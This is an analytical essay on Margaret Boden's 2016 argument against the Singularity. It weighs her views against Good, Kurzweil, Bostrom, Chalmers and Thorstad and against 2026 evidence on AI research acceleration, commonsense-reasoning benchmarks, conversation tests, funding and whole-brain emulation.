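# Margaret Boden's rejection of the Singularity in "AI: Its Nature and Future" (2016)

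## The Singularity claims and the step that Boden denied

Margaret Boden (1936 to 2025) was a British cognitive scientist who worked at the University of Sussex from 1965. She studied medical sciences and then philosophy at Cambridge, took a doctorate in social psychology at Harvard, and in 1987 became founding dean of Sussex's School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, which combined psychology, philosophy and computing. She was interested in artificial intelligence (AI) largely because she was interested in people, and she thought that ideas from programming could be applied to the whole of psychology. The last chapter (pages 147 to 169) of *AI: Its Nature and Future*, her short survey of the field published by Oxford University Press in 2016, is about the Singularity. Boden knew the debate first-hand, having sat on the panel on long-term AI futures that met at Asilomar in California in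 2009 and attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI.

Boden, a sceptic, defines the Singularity at the start of the chapter (page 147) as the proposed point in time at which machines become more intelligent than humans. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across the whole range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human intelligence in all areas. Believers in the Singularity argue that AI will reach the human level and then improve itself until it is superintelligent. After that, they say, machines will make the important decisions, and the result will be either a utopia without disease, poverty or even death, or a catastrophe that may wipe out humanity.

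### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The second step is the oldest. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in 1965 in a passage that Bostrom quotes in full in *Superintelligence* (2014). Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Boden summarises Good accurately. However, Good assumes the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and nothing in the passage shows that anyone will ever build one.

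Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity" in a 1993 essay. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Boden fairly presents Vinge as the pessimist among the prophets, but her definition is narrower than his idea. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might also come from networks of computers, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. An argument against human-level AI does not rule out the last two routes.

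The optimist is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. Boden says that Kurzweil expects AGI by 2030 and a transformation of human life by 2045. She reports the dates correctly, but Kurzweil reserves the word "Singularity" for the upheaval of 2045, whereas on Boden's definition the Singularity would fall much closer to 2030. Kurzweil gets these dates by extending exponential trends in technology, above all Moore's law of computer hardware.

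Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argues differently from Kurzweil, and Boden's chapter does not fully reflect the difference. Her attack on exponential trends applies to Kurzweil's method. Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* by noting that economic history looks like a series of ever faster growth modes, but immediately adds that "we do not place much weight on this observation". He then drops the word "singularity" because it has gathered too many meanings and an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He keeps Good's intelligence explosion, which in his view needs no curve-fitting to support it. He thinks AI might pass human level without slowing down, and that the risks of what lies beyond would merit close study even if the probability were only moderately small.

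Bostrom also accepts much of the sceptics' account of AI's history. Since the 1940s, forecasters have tended to put human-level machines about twenty years away, and the predicted date has moved back a year every year. Bostrom infers only that the pioneers underestimated the difficulty, which leaves open how great it is. Boden and Bostrom therefore disagree less about the past than one might expect. To answer Bostrom, Boden needs a reason to think that the remaining difficulty is very large, and refuting trend lines does not provide one.

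### Where her denial falls

In the abstract of *Human-level AI*, a 2015 lecture for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Boden wrote, "No AGI means no Singularity." She said AGI was not on the horizon and might never be achieved, because of obstacles such as relevance and computer vision. She thus disputed the first of the three steps, on which the other two depend.

Boden accepted that AI could in principle equal human intelligence. In a June 2016 Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she said that there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain" and that it works according to scientific principles, most of them still unknown, that computers could conceivably simulate. She thought AI probably would not equal human intelligence in practice, because the project is too difficult and too expensive. She also conceded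 more than a sceptic has to, saying that if AI could equal human intelligence, it could probably also surpass it. The chapter likewise contains no separate argument against an intelligence explosion once AGI exists.

A more careful statement of the believers' case helps to show how much this leaves in place. The philosopher David Chalmers gave one in 2010, with the premises laid out one at a time:

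1. There will be AI, meaning machine intelligence of at least human level, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, deliberate prevention or a lack of inclination.

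Boden objects to premise 1. She nearly agrees with premise 2, although her "could probably" is weaker than "will, soon after". She doesn't address premise 3, and an AI that surpassed people could still fall far short of Chalmers's superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Her two practical reasons also affect premise 1 differently. If AGI is too difficult, the premise is false, or at least much less probable. If AGI is merely too expensive, or if researchers have lost interest in it (she told the interviewer that most had given up on the dream of a single integrated intelligence), Chalmers can reply that this is a defeater, which the premise already allows for. A lack of money or interest can also disappear within a few years. Her argument therefore has to rest on the difficulty. And because Chalmers allows centuries, someone who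 finds Kurzweil's dates absurd may still accept premise 1. To reject it, Boden needs the stronger of her two thoughts, that AGI may never come.

### The step she left alone

Other sceptics grant premise 1 but reject a later step in the argument. Thorstad opens *Against the singularity hypothesis* with the panel on which Boden had served. In its report, the panel regretted a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". Thorstad then grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that believers expect afterwards.

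The dispute is easiest to follow in Bostrom's terms, which Thorstad adopts in order to criticise them:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Suppose that the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time, which is called hyperbolic growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. The machine improves itself in all three cases, but something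 like an explosion follows only in the first two.

The Singularity claims depend on intelligence growing very steeply. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is fast but not sudden. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

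Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. First, sustained growth of this sort is an extraordinary claim and requires extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that this difficulty is a feature of the problem, so artificial researchers would face it too. Third, bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can be accelerated without limit and the rest cannot be accelerated at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Fourth, energy, capital and physics limit hardware. Fifth, exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

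Against this, Chalmers relies on what Thorstad calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers says that a modest difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

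Thorstad's argument seems safer for a sceptic than Boden's, because the arrival of AGI would refute only hers. His can also be tested by measurement, and in November 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR published several relevant studies.

METR's "time horizon" measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. On METR's original chart, this horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the evidence on public models. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the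 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's study of the AI company Anthropic is more directly relevant. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The public cannot check much of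 this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

A small experiment suggests the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with a result that could be timed, and people worked alongside the AI.

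Research that needs judgment is going less well. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for the same update, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, the newest models rated "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies recorded.

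Some of this counts against Thorstad, because AI is now speeding up AI research, which is the beginning of the loop Good described. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers of the Anthropic study tended to merge. Davidson takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. A doubling achieved mainly through extra research labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already cancels any gain from such labour. The shortage could still limit progress later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

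Thorstad's arithmetic also shows that research can double in speed despite a very severe bottleneck, because speed doubles if half the work becomes instantaneous and the other half does not change at all. And a year of acceleration at one company is again a sample from one stretch of the curve, which is the fault Thorstad found in Chalmers. The METR results make it hard to deny that a feedback loop has started, but they do not show how recalcitrance will behave several orders of magnitude further on, which is what the believers' second step concerns.

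They raise a more awkward question for Boden, which is whether "No AGI means no Singularity" is true. Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, not one that can also see, move and feel its way around the world as people do. The systems METR studied are not AGI in Boden's sense, yet they already contribute to the design of their successors. If that contribution can grow without the missing human abilities, the second step could begin before the first is complete, and a narrow machine researcher might be what finally produces AGI. Boden could answer that choosing what to research takes the kind of judgment that the models still lack. That answer is reasonable as of late 2026, but the models are closing the gap with people.

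### How firmly she held it

In the chapter, Boden calls her view a bet. She admits that she has no conclusive argument and allows that a much delayed Singularity might happen. She was blunter in the Oxford University Press interview, where she called the notion of the Singularity "nonsense". But the reason she gave was about the present, that "we are nowhere near simulating general human intelligence", and a few lines later she said only that human-level AI "probably won't" happen. Two years later, when the British Academy Review asked her about a robot takeover, her first reason for not expecting one was still that the machines would not be intelligent enough. She presented this too as her opinion rather than something she could prove.

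Boden's forecast is best read as a judgment of probability with no date attached. Kurzweil's forecast fails if 2030 passes without AGI, but Boden's can fail only if someone builds AGI, and a long wait without it would not prove her right.

Reviewers tended to state Boden's conclusion more firmly than she did. Physics World's *An artificial threat?* (2016) called the last chapter insightful and reported its conclusion that the Singularity may be possible in theory but is "effectively never going to happen in practice". This keeps her distinction between principle and practice but omits that she offered her conclusion as a bet. The Spectator's *Dancing with robots* (2016) said little about the argument. It found that Boden "really knows her stuff" and is clear on the enduring limitations of AI, but that general readers will struggle to follow her when she gets technical.

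## Was human-level AI out of practical reach?

Boden defends her bet under the heading "Skepticism Defended" (pages 153 to 155). Two of her premises are practical: AI lacks abilities that a general intelligence would need, and nobody is likely to pay to supply them. In her 2015 Cambridge lecture, she named three obstacles: judging what is relevant, the lack of a "semantic web", and computer vision. She was just as doubtful about conversation and emotional understanding.

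### Relevance

AI researchers call the difficulty of getting a machine to tell which facts are relevant in a situation the frame problem. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version in 1969. They wanted programs to reason logically about actions, and found that a programmer has to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Moving a box changes its position but not its colour, nor the colour of anything else. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, this could take almost 100,000 statements. Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

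That did not solve the wider problem, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated with a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out, knowing the bomb is on it but failing to infer that the bomb will come too. A second robot tries to work out every consequence of its plan. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third tries to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and runs out of time listing those to ignore.

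Calum Chace, who writes about superintelligence, reports on his blog that Boden gave the example of two blackberry pickers, a young man who can gather 30 pounds in a day and a young woman who can gather 20. She said an AI will predict that they will gather 50 pounds on a joint trip. Adults smile and say it may be a good deal less, because they suspect the two will distract each other. The sum is right only if being together doesn't affect how much either of them picks, and the question doesn't include that information. People fill the gap with what they know about young people, without first having to rule out the weather or the size of the baskets.

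Putting this puzzle to a current model would prove little, since it may have been in the model's training data. The closest systematic test comes from mathematics education. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 problems, five times each, and marked the answers by hand. One classic problem asks how many one-metre planks a man can get from four planks of 2.5 metres. Arithmetic gives ten, but the answer is eight, because he cannot join the half-metre offcuts. On 39 classic problems, nearly all of which require this kind of practical sense, acceptable answers rose from 51% with GPT-3.5 to 80% with GPT-5. Where the real-world context changed the answer, as it does with the blackberries, o3 took it into account 85% of the time.

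The models did worse on problems with no sensible answer. One of these gives the number of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. Even o3 calculated an answer to 29% of such problems. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models do not make sense of word problems at all, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. In the original French study of 1980, 78% of first- and second-graders also worked out an age for the captain, possibly because they thought a mathematics lesson required a numerical answer. The models had likewise been told that they were solving a mathematical word problem.

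A question that spread online in early 2026 gives Boden better support. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon post whose author wanted to wash a car and asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) then tried distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres on seven models, which had to answer without reasoning first. Driving is correct at every distance, so distance should not have affected the answers, but it influenced every model. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking however the question was phrased.

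Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions of this type, such as how to carry water with a slotted spoon or refuel an electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the impossible step with numbers to encourage calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the impossibility and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so in less than 30%. These figures are weak evidence about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model had got wrong, and they tested no people for comparison.

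In some responses, a model noticed the problem and carried on regardless. For these cases, Wu and colleagues asked four of the models directly about the underlying fact, without the misleading task, and the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues infer that the models have the knowledge but the framing suppresses it. This may not be true of cases where a model showed no sign of noticing anything, because the check didn't cover them.

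It is also a poor rebuttal of Boden. Dennett's first robot had the knowledge too, and the frame problem is about failing to use what one knows at the right moment. But the failure can disappear easily, which does count against her. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when its instructions consisted of a short reasoning framework. With the same framework inside longer instructions written for a commercial product, it was right in none of 20 trials under one version and 6 of 20 under another. The fault is a serious nuisance, but because it depends so much on the instructions, the model does not seem to lack the underlying ability.

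Scores on everyday reasoning have risen quickly. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 81.9%, just below the human average of 83.7%. Tabbit (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% by September 2026. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it could be wrong by several points, and Fable 5.1's lead over it means little. An error of that size is too small to explain the rise from 41.7%.

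*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) explicitly tests the frame problem. Oka asked 13 models to guide a visitor through a city to a library, and gave them a list of ten things happening in the city, including a building about to collapse and mimosa in flower. Oka then closed a path and added a second destination. The model o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, while several small models scored near zero. GPT-4o marked the answers, including its own. The larger weakness is that Oka supplied the list. Sorting ten given facts is far easier than finding the one that matters among everything one knows, which the blackberry puzzle requires.

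### The semantic web

The semantic web was a plan, promoted by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, to make web pages that programs as well as people could interpret. A program can match the words on an ordinary page but cannot determine what they refer to. On the semantic web, authors would add labels from a shared formal vocabulary, stating that a certain hotel is in Brighton and that Brighton is a town by the sea. A program could then infer that the hotel is in a seaside town, even if no page says so, and could combine facts from sites whose authors had not coordinated with each other. This was attractive for AGI because a general intelligence has to draw on knowledge from every field, which is more than programmers can enter by hand.

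Language models made this route unnecessary because they learn from ordinary, unlabelled text. As Strohmaier and colleagues explain, the software cuts text into short units called tokens, and the model learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token from the ones before it. This turned out to be enough for a model to answer questions in almost any field. Boden was right that a general intelligence needs very broad knowledge, but wrong to treat the lack of the semantic web as a key obstacle.

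A database of labelled facts returns the same answer every time, but a language model may not. Google DeepMind's test of this, Humanity's First Exam, measures how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The best score was 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Strohmaier and colleagues go further and call a model's knowledge a statistical echo of its training data, without any contact with reality. They may be right, but their objection is different from Boden's, and it would also apply to the semantic web, whose labels are only symbols too.

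### Jokes, feelings and conversation

Boden's second example in the lecture was a joke her young granddaughter liked to tell: "What do you call two robbers in an underwear shop? A pair of nickers." (To nick is British slang for to steal, and knickers are underpants.) The child enjoyed the adults' mock-shocked laughter but did not understand the joke, and Boden said an AI could not understand it either. Chace reports that some of the audience were unconvinced and that a lively debate followed.

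The doubters were right about written puns. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) reports that some models explain puns as well as people do, or better. Explanation is the right test, because a model that only recognised puns would be in the granddaughter's position. *Pun Unintended* (2025) describes models' grasp of humour as an illusion, but it also reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 recognised between 92% and 100% of the puns in several collections. That figure covers only sentences that were puns, so a model that called every sentence a pun would score 100%. Spoken puns are harder. In *Words at Play* (2026), some audio models matched human volunteers on certain tasks but were much worse at working out what a pun meant. The comparison used only 60 items per task and three volunteers.

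Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and feel, and they test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look. Oka cites a comparison with more than 1,900 people in which GPT-4 did as well as they did on such stories but was weak at detecting rudeness. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 also did better than people at understanding irony. However, models that pass the standard stories can fail when a detail is changed, such as when a container is made transparent so that the character can see inside.

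Harder tests show larger gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a program searched for stories that were difficult to follow, and GPT-4o scored just above chance. It also describes a role-playing test of emotions, desires and beliefs, on which even strong models did worse than people. A broader study, *CogToM* (2026), gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, more than 8,000 items of 46 kinds and found very uneven results with persistent weak spots. Models up to GPT-5.1, all since replaced by newer ones, showed real competence, but it was patchier than an adult's.

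Boden made her boldest prediction in an interview at the start of 2018, when she called it "sheer fantasy" that a machine might ever talk with an educated, intelligent person "in a rich and subtle way about matters of human interest" (Bealing 2018, *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*). She added that many of her colleagues in AI thought she was "nuts" to doubt that machines would ever surpass people in every area.

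Seven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a larger and looser experiment in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. Players facing a bot identified it correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

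These experiments alone do not show that machines can hold a rich and subtle conversation, because they tested only whether a machine could pass for a human during a few minutes of small talk. But educated people now discuss their reading, work and illnesses with chatbots at length, and many find it worthwhile, so the prediction was wrong about what machines can say.

Boden could also reply that machines lack understanding. In Dublin in 2017 she imagined a robot nanny watching *Bambi* with a child when Bambi's mother is shot. The robot might tell the child that it is only a story, but in Boden's view it would not understand the child's distress. *AI hype prompts awareness of human side* (O'Connell, 2017) quotes her as saying, "There is no understanding." If conversation counts as rich only when both parties understand it, no transcript could refute her claim, but the claim then no longer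 bears on the Singularity. Believers predict what machines will be able to do, and a machine that talked, planned and invented better than any human would satisfy them whether or not it understood anything.

### Vision

Computer vision was changing quickly, and Boden's example of its limits was already out of date. Chace reports that she said AI systems could recognise animal faces only from the front, and that several audience members objected that Google's and Facebook's systems already recognised them from any angle.

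Recognising a face is only a small part of seeing, though, and progress on the rest has been slower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, places that haven't been arranged for them. Self-driving cars are the notable exception, since they now operate on a mass scale in unstructured city streets, with promising early safety records. Boden's view of AGI includes seeing and moving about as people do, so her doubts have held up best in robotics.

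### Money

The funding premise has fared worst. Boden cites two brain projects, costing £1 billion and $3 billion, and doubts that anyone would provide the even larger sums needed for an artificial mind. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. At that rate, Nvidia's customers spend about as much on its data-centre equipment every four days as both brain projects were to cost over many years.

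Much of this money pays for running products that people already use, and a sceptic could fairly say that little of it is meant for AGI. But Boden's comparison with brain projects is mistaken because it treats AGI as a single scientific project that governments must fund before it yields anything. Companies have found that they can sell each partial success and spend the proceeds on the next model. Her remaining argument is that the task is difficult, which money might or might not overcome.

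### From "cannot" to "will not"

Most of these examples support the inference that because AI cannot do a certain thing now, it will not do it for a very long time, and perhaps never. The best reason for accepting this is the field's long record of failed forecasts, which Bostrom himself concedes. Boden told Bealing that many problems from the 1950s and 1960s were still unsolved. Anyone who predicted in 1960, 1975 or 1990 that human-level AI was more than twenty years away was right.

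A simple calculation shows how far such a record can take her. Suppose that every year brings the same unknown chance of AGI, and that in 1956, when the field got its name, every value of that chance was equally likely. After n years without AGI, the probability of at least m more is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Applied to the sixty years up to 2016, this calculation gives an 81% probability of reaching the end of 2030 without AGI, but only 42% of reaching the end of 2100 without it. Assuming a lower chance of AGI in the first year, about 1%, raises the figures to 92% and 66%. In Dublin, Boden called AGI by 2030 "nonsense" and said she was sceptical about it "within this century". The record supports her dismissal of the 2030 date much better than her scepticism about the century. It cannot support a claim that AGI will never arrive, which would need a separate argument.

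The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful, for a reason Boden herself gave. She told Bealing that the recent advances were technical rather than theoretical, because computers had only recently become powerful enough to exploit ideas from the 1980s. So for thirty years AI had been unable to do things for which the basic ideas already existed. An observer in 1990 could not have told which failures needed a new theory and which needed only a faster machine, and a list of what AI could not do in 2015 doesn't show this either. The years after 2016 also differed from the sixty before because far more money and computing power were available.

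Boden's forecasts have a mixed record. She was wrong about funding, the need for a semantic web, the explanation of puns, and conversation, at least in any sense that can be tested. These predictions failed within about ten years, although she had expected such limits to last for a very long time. Her doubts about relevance, social understanding and physical skill are still in dispute. Models now have much of the ability she thought they would lack, but they use it unreliably, and robots are further behind. AGI had not arrived by December 2026. How long that stays true depends on whether the remaining failures are separate faults that engineers can fix one at a time or symptoms of a gap in the theory.

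## Does building a mind require a theory of the mind?

Boden believed that AI lacked the theory it would need to reach human level. In the Oxford University Press interview she said that much greater computing power and storage would certainly come but would not be enough: "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware." She added that nobody could build truly human-level AI without "a complete theoretical understanding" of how all of human psychology works. Requiring a complete theory is a far stronger claim than requiring powerful ideas, and her reply to Kurzweil depends only on the weaker claim.

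### Hardware and the virtual machine

Boden's reply depends on the idea of a virtual machine, the information-processing system that runs on physical hardware. The same laptop can play chess or do accounts, and an engineer would not learn the rules of chess by measuring every voltage inside it. Boden sees the mind as a virtual machine running on the brain. Anyone who wants to build a mind therefore has to know which virtual machine to build, because running the wrong one on a faster processor would not produce a mind.

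Boden used eating with a knife and fork to show how much a theory of the mind would have to cover. The diner has to see where the meat ends and the plate begins, press harder when the meat is tough while holding the fork steady, and stop cutting to answer a question. Hunger, manners and the wish to finish before the food goes cold all affect the timing. A researcher might model any one of these processes, but a person combines them without effort, and an artificial mind would have to do the same.

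Kurzweil's case starts from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components manufacturers could most economically put on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. In Boden's version, the computing power available for a dollar doubles every year, which is closer to Kurzweil's generalisation than to what Moore said. Over thirty years, annual doubling multiplies a quantity by about a billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 33,000.

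Kurzweil estimated that imitating the functions of a brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020. Boden accepted that computers might match the brain's raw processing power in the 2020s, but denied that intelligence would follow. She had told Else (2015) much the same in *We must pull together to grasp consciousness*, adding that people would first have to understand how the brain processes information well enough to build a system that could do the same. One reviewer of her book agreed, and compared inferring growth in intelligence from growth in processing power to expecting the continents to grow because the world's population does.

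That comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, who did not think hardware was enough. He expected neuroscientists to supply the software during the 2020s by reverse-engineering the brain. His forecast therefore depends on brain science as well as chips, and brain science has lagged behind, as Boden would have expected. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. A single current processor is fast enough but has only a fraction of the necessary memory. Other researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but only as tests of feasibility. All these models lack data about real brains.

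### Copying a brain without explaining it

Whole-brain emulation is meant to avoid the need for a theory by copying a working brain. A laboratory would preserve the brain, image it in very thin slices, trace its neurons and their connections, and run the result on a computer. Boden argues against this on pages 155 to 158, saying that a map of neurons does not show what they compute. Her example is the worm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and their connections are known, but she says nobody could sort its synapses (the junctions between neurons) into excitatory ones, which make the receiving neuron more active, and inhibitory ones, which make it less active.

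Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had already replied to part of this. On their account, an emulation requires a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. If a brain in state x(t) receives input I, then its next state and its output are

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

An emulation has to follow the same internal rule as the system it copies, whereas a simulation only has to produce the right output. The people building an emulation don't need to know what any part of that system is for. For example, if the mind binds ideas together through rhythmic firing across the brain, an accurate model of the neurons would produce the rhythm, and with it the binding, even if the programmers knew about neither.

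Sandberg and Bostrom say that researchers would still need some understanding of function, to recognise which data are relevant and to test whether the copy works. Whole-brain emulation also assumes "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail, the brain's fine structure does not affect its larger-scale behaviour. Most participants in their 2007 workshop placed this level between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

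Boden's objection about the worm's synapses applies to copying, because a programmer who does not know which synapses excite and which inhibit does not have f, and the copy will fail. Her conclusion, however, is about explanation: that a map would leave us ignorant of how the mind works. This is probably true, but it doesn't help her against the believers, because a copied mind could be as intelligent as the original even if nobody understood how either one worked.

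Language models already show that people can copy a system without being able to fully explain it. Their developers know the strength of every connection and the exact rule that turns input into output. They can reproduce a model perfectly by copying a file, but they can explain only part of how it works. Boden was right that a complete wiring diagram is not an explanation, and Sandberg and Bostrom were right that making a copy does not require an explanation.

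### Worms

Researchers have made some progress on the problem Boden raised. In *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data*, Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues (2020) looked at which signalling chemicals each worm neuron produces and which receptors are on the neurons it signals to. From this they predicted the sign (excitatory or inhibitory) of more than two-thirds of 20,589 synapses, and found about four excitatory synapses for every inhibitory one. In *Computational Inference of Synaptic Polarities in Neuronal Networks*, Harris, Wytock and Kovács (2022) inferred 356 signs in addition to 1,752 that they treated as known.

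But direct measurement suggests that the signs are only part of the problem. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Of the 23,433 pairs of neurons they covered, about 6% passed a strict test for a reliable response, and 11% of those responses were inhibitory.

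They then compared these responses with the predictions of a model based on the wiring diagram. The predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements helped, but agreement was still poor. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to, sometimes affecting them in less than a second. Another is that a neuron equipped to inhibit its partner with one chemical can still excite it with another. Boden's example therefore understated the difficulty, because even a complete list of excitatory and inhibitory synapses would not be enough to predict what the worm's neurons do.

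Models of whole worms are correspondingly modest. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 neurons and moves a virtual body in a realistic zigzag, but its makers had to choose the synapses' properties to make it reproduce recorded activity. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, which predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting nine times as far would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

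### Flies, mice and people

The maps are improving quickly. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Models based on earlier fly maps correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Michigan Public (2024) reported on a model of the fly's visual system that predicts the behaviour of individual neurons.

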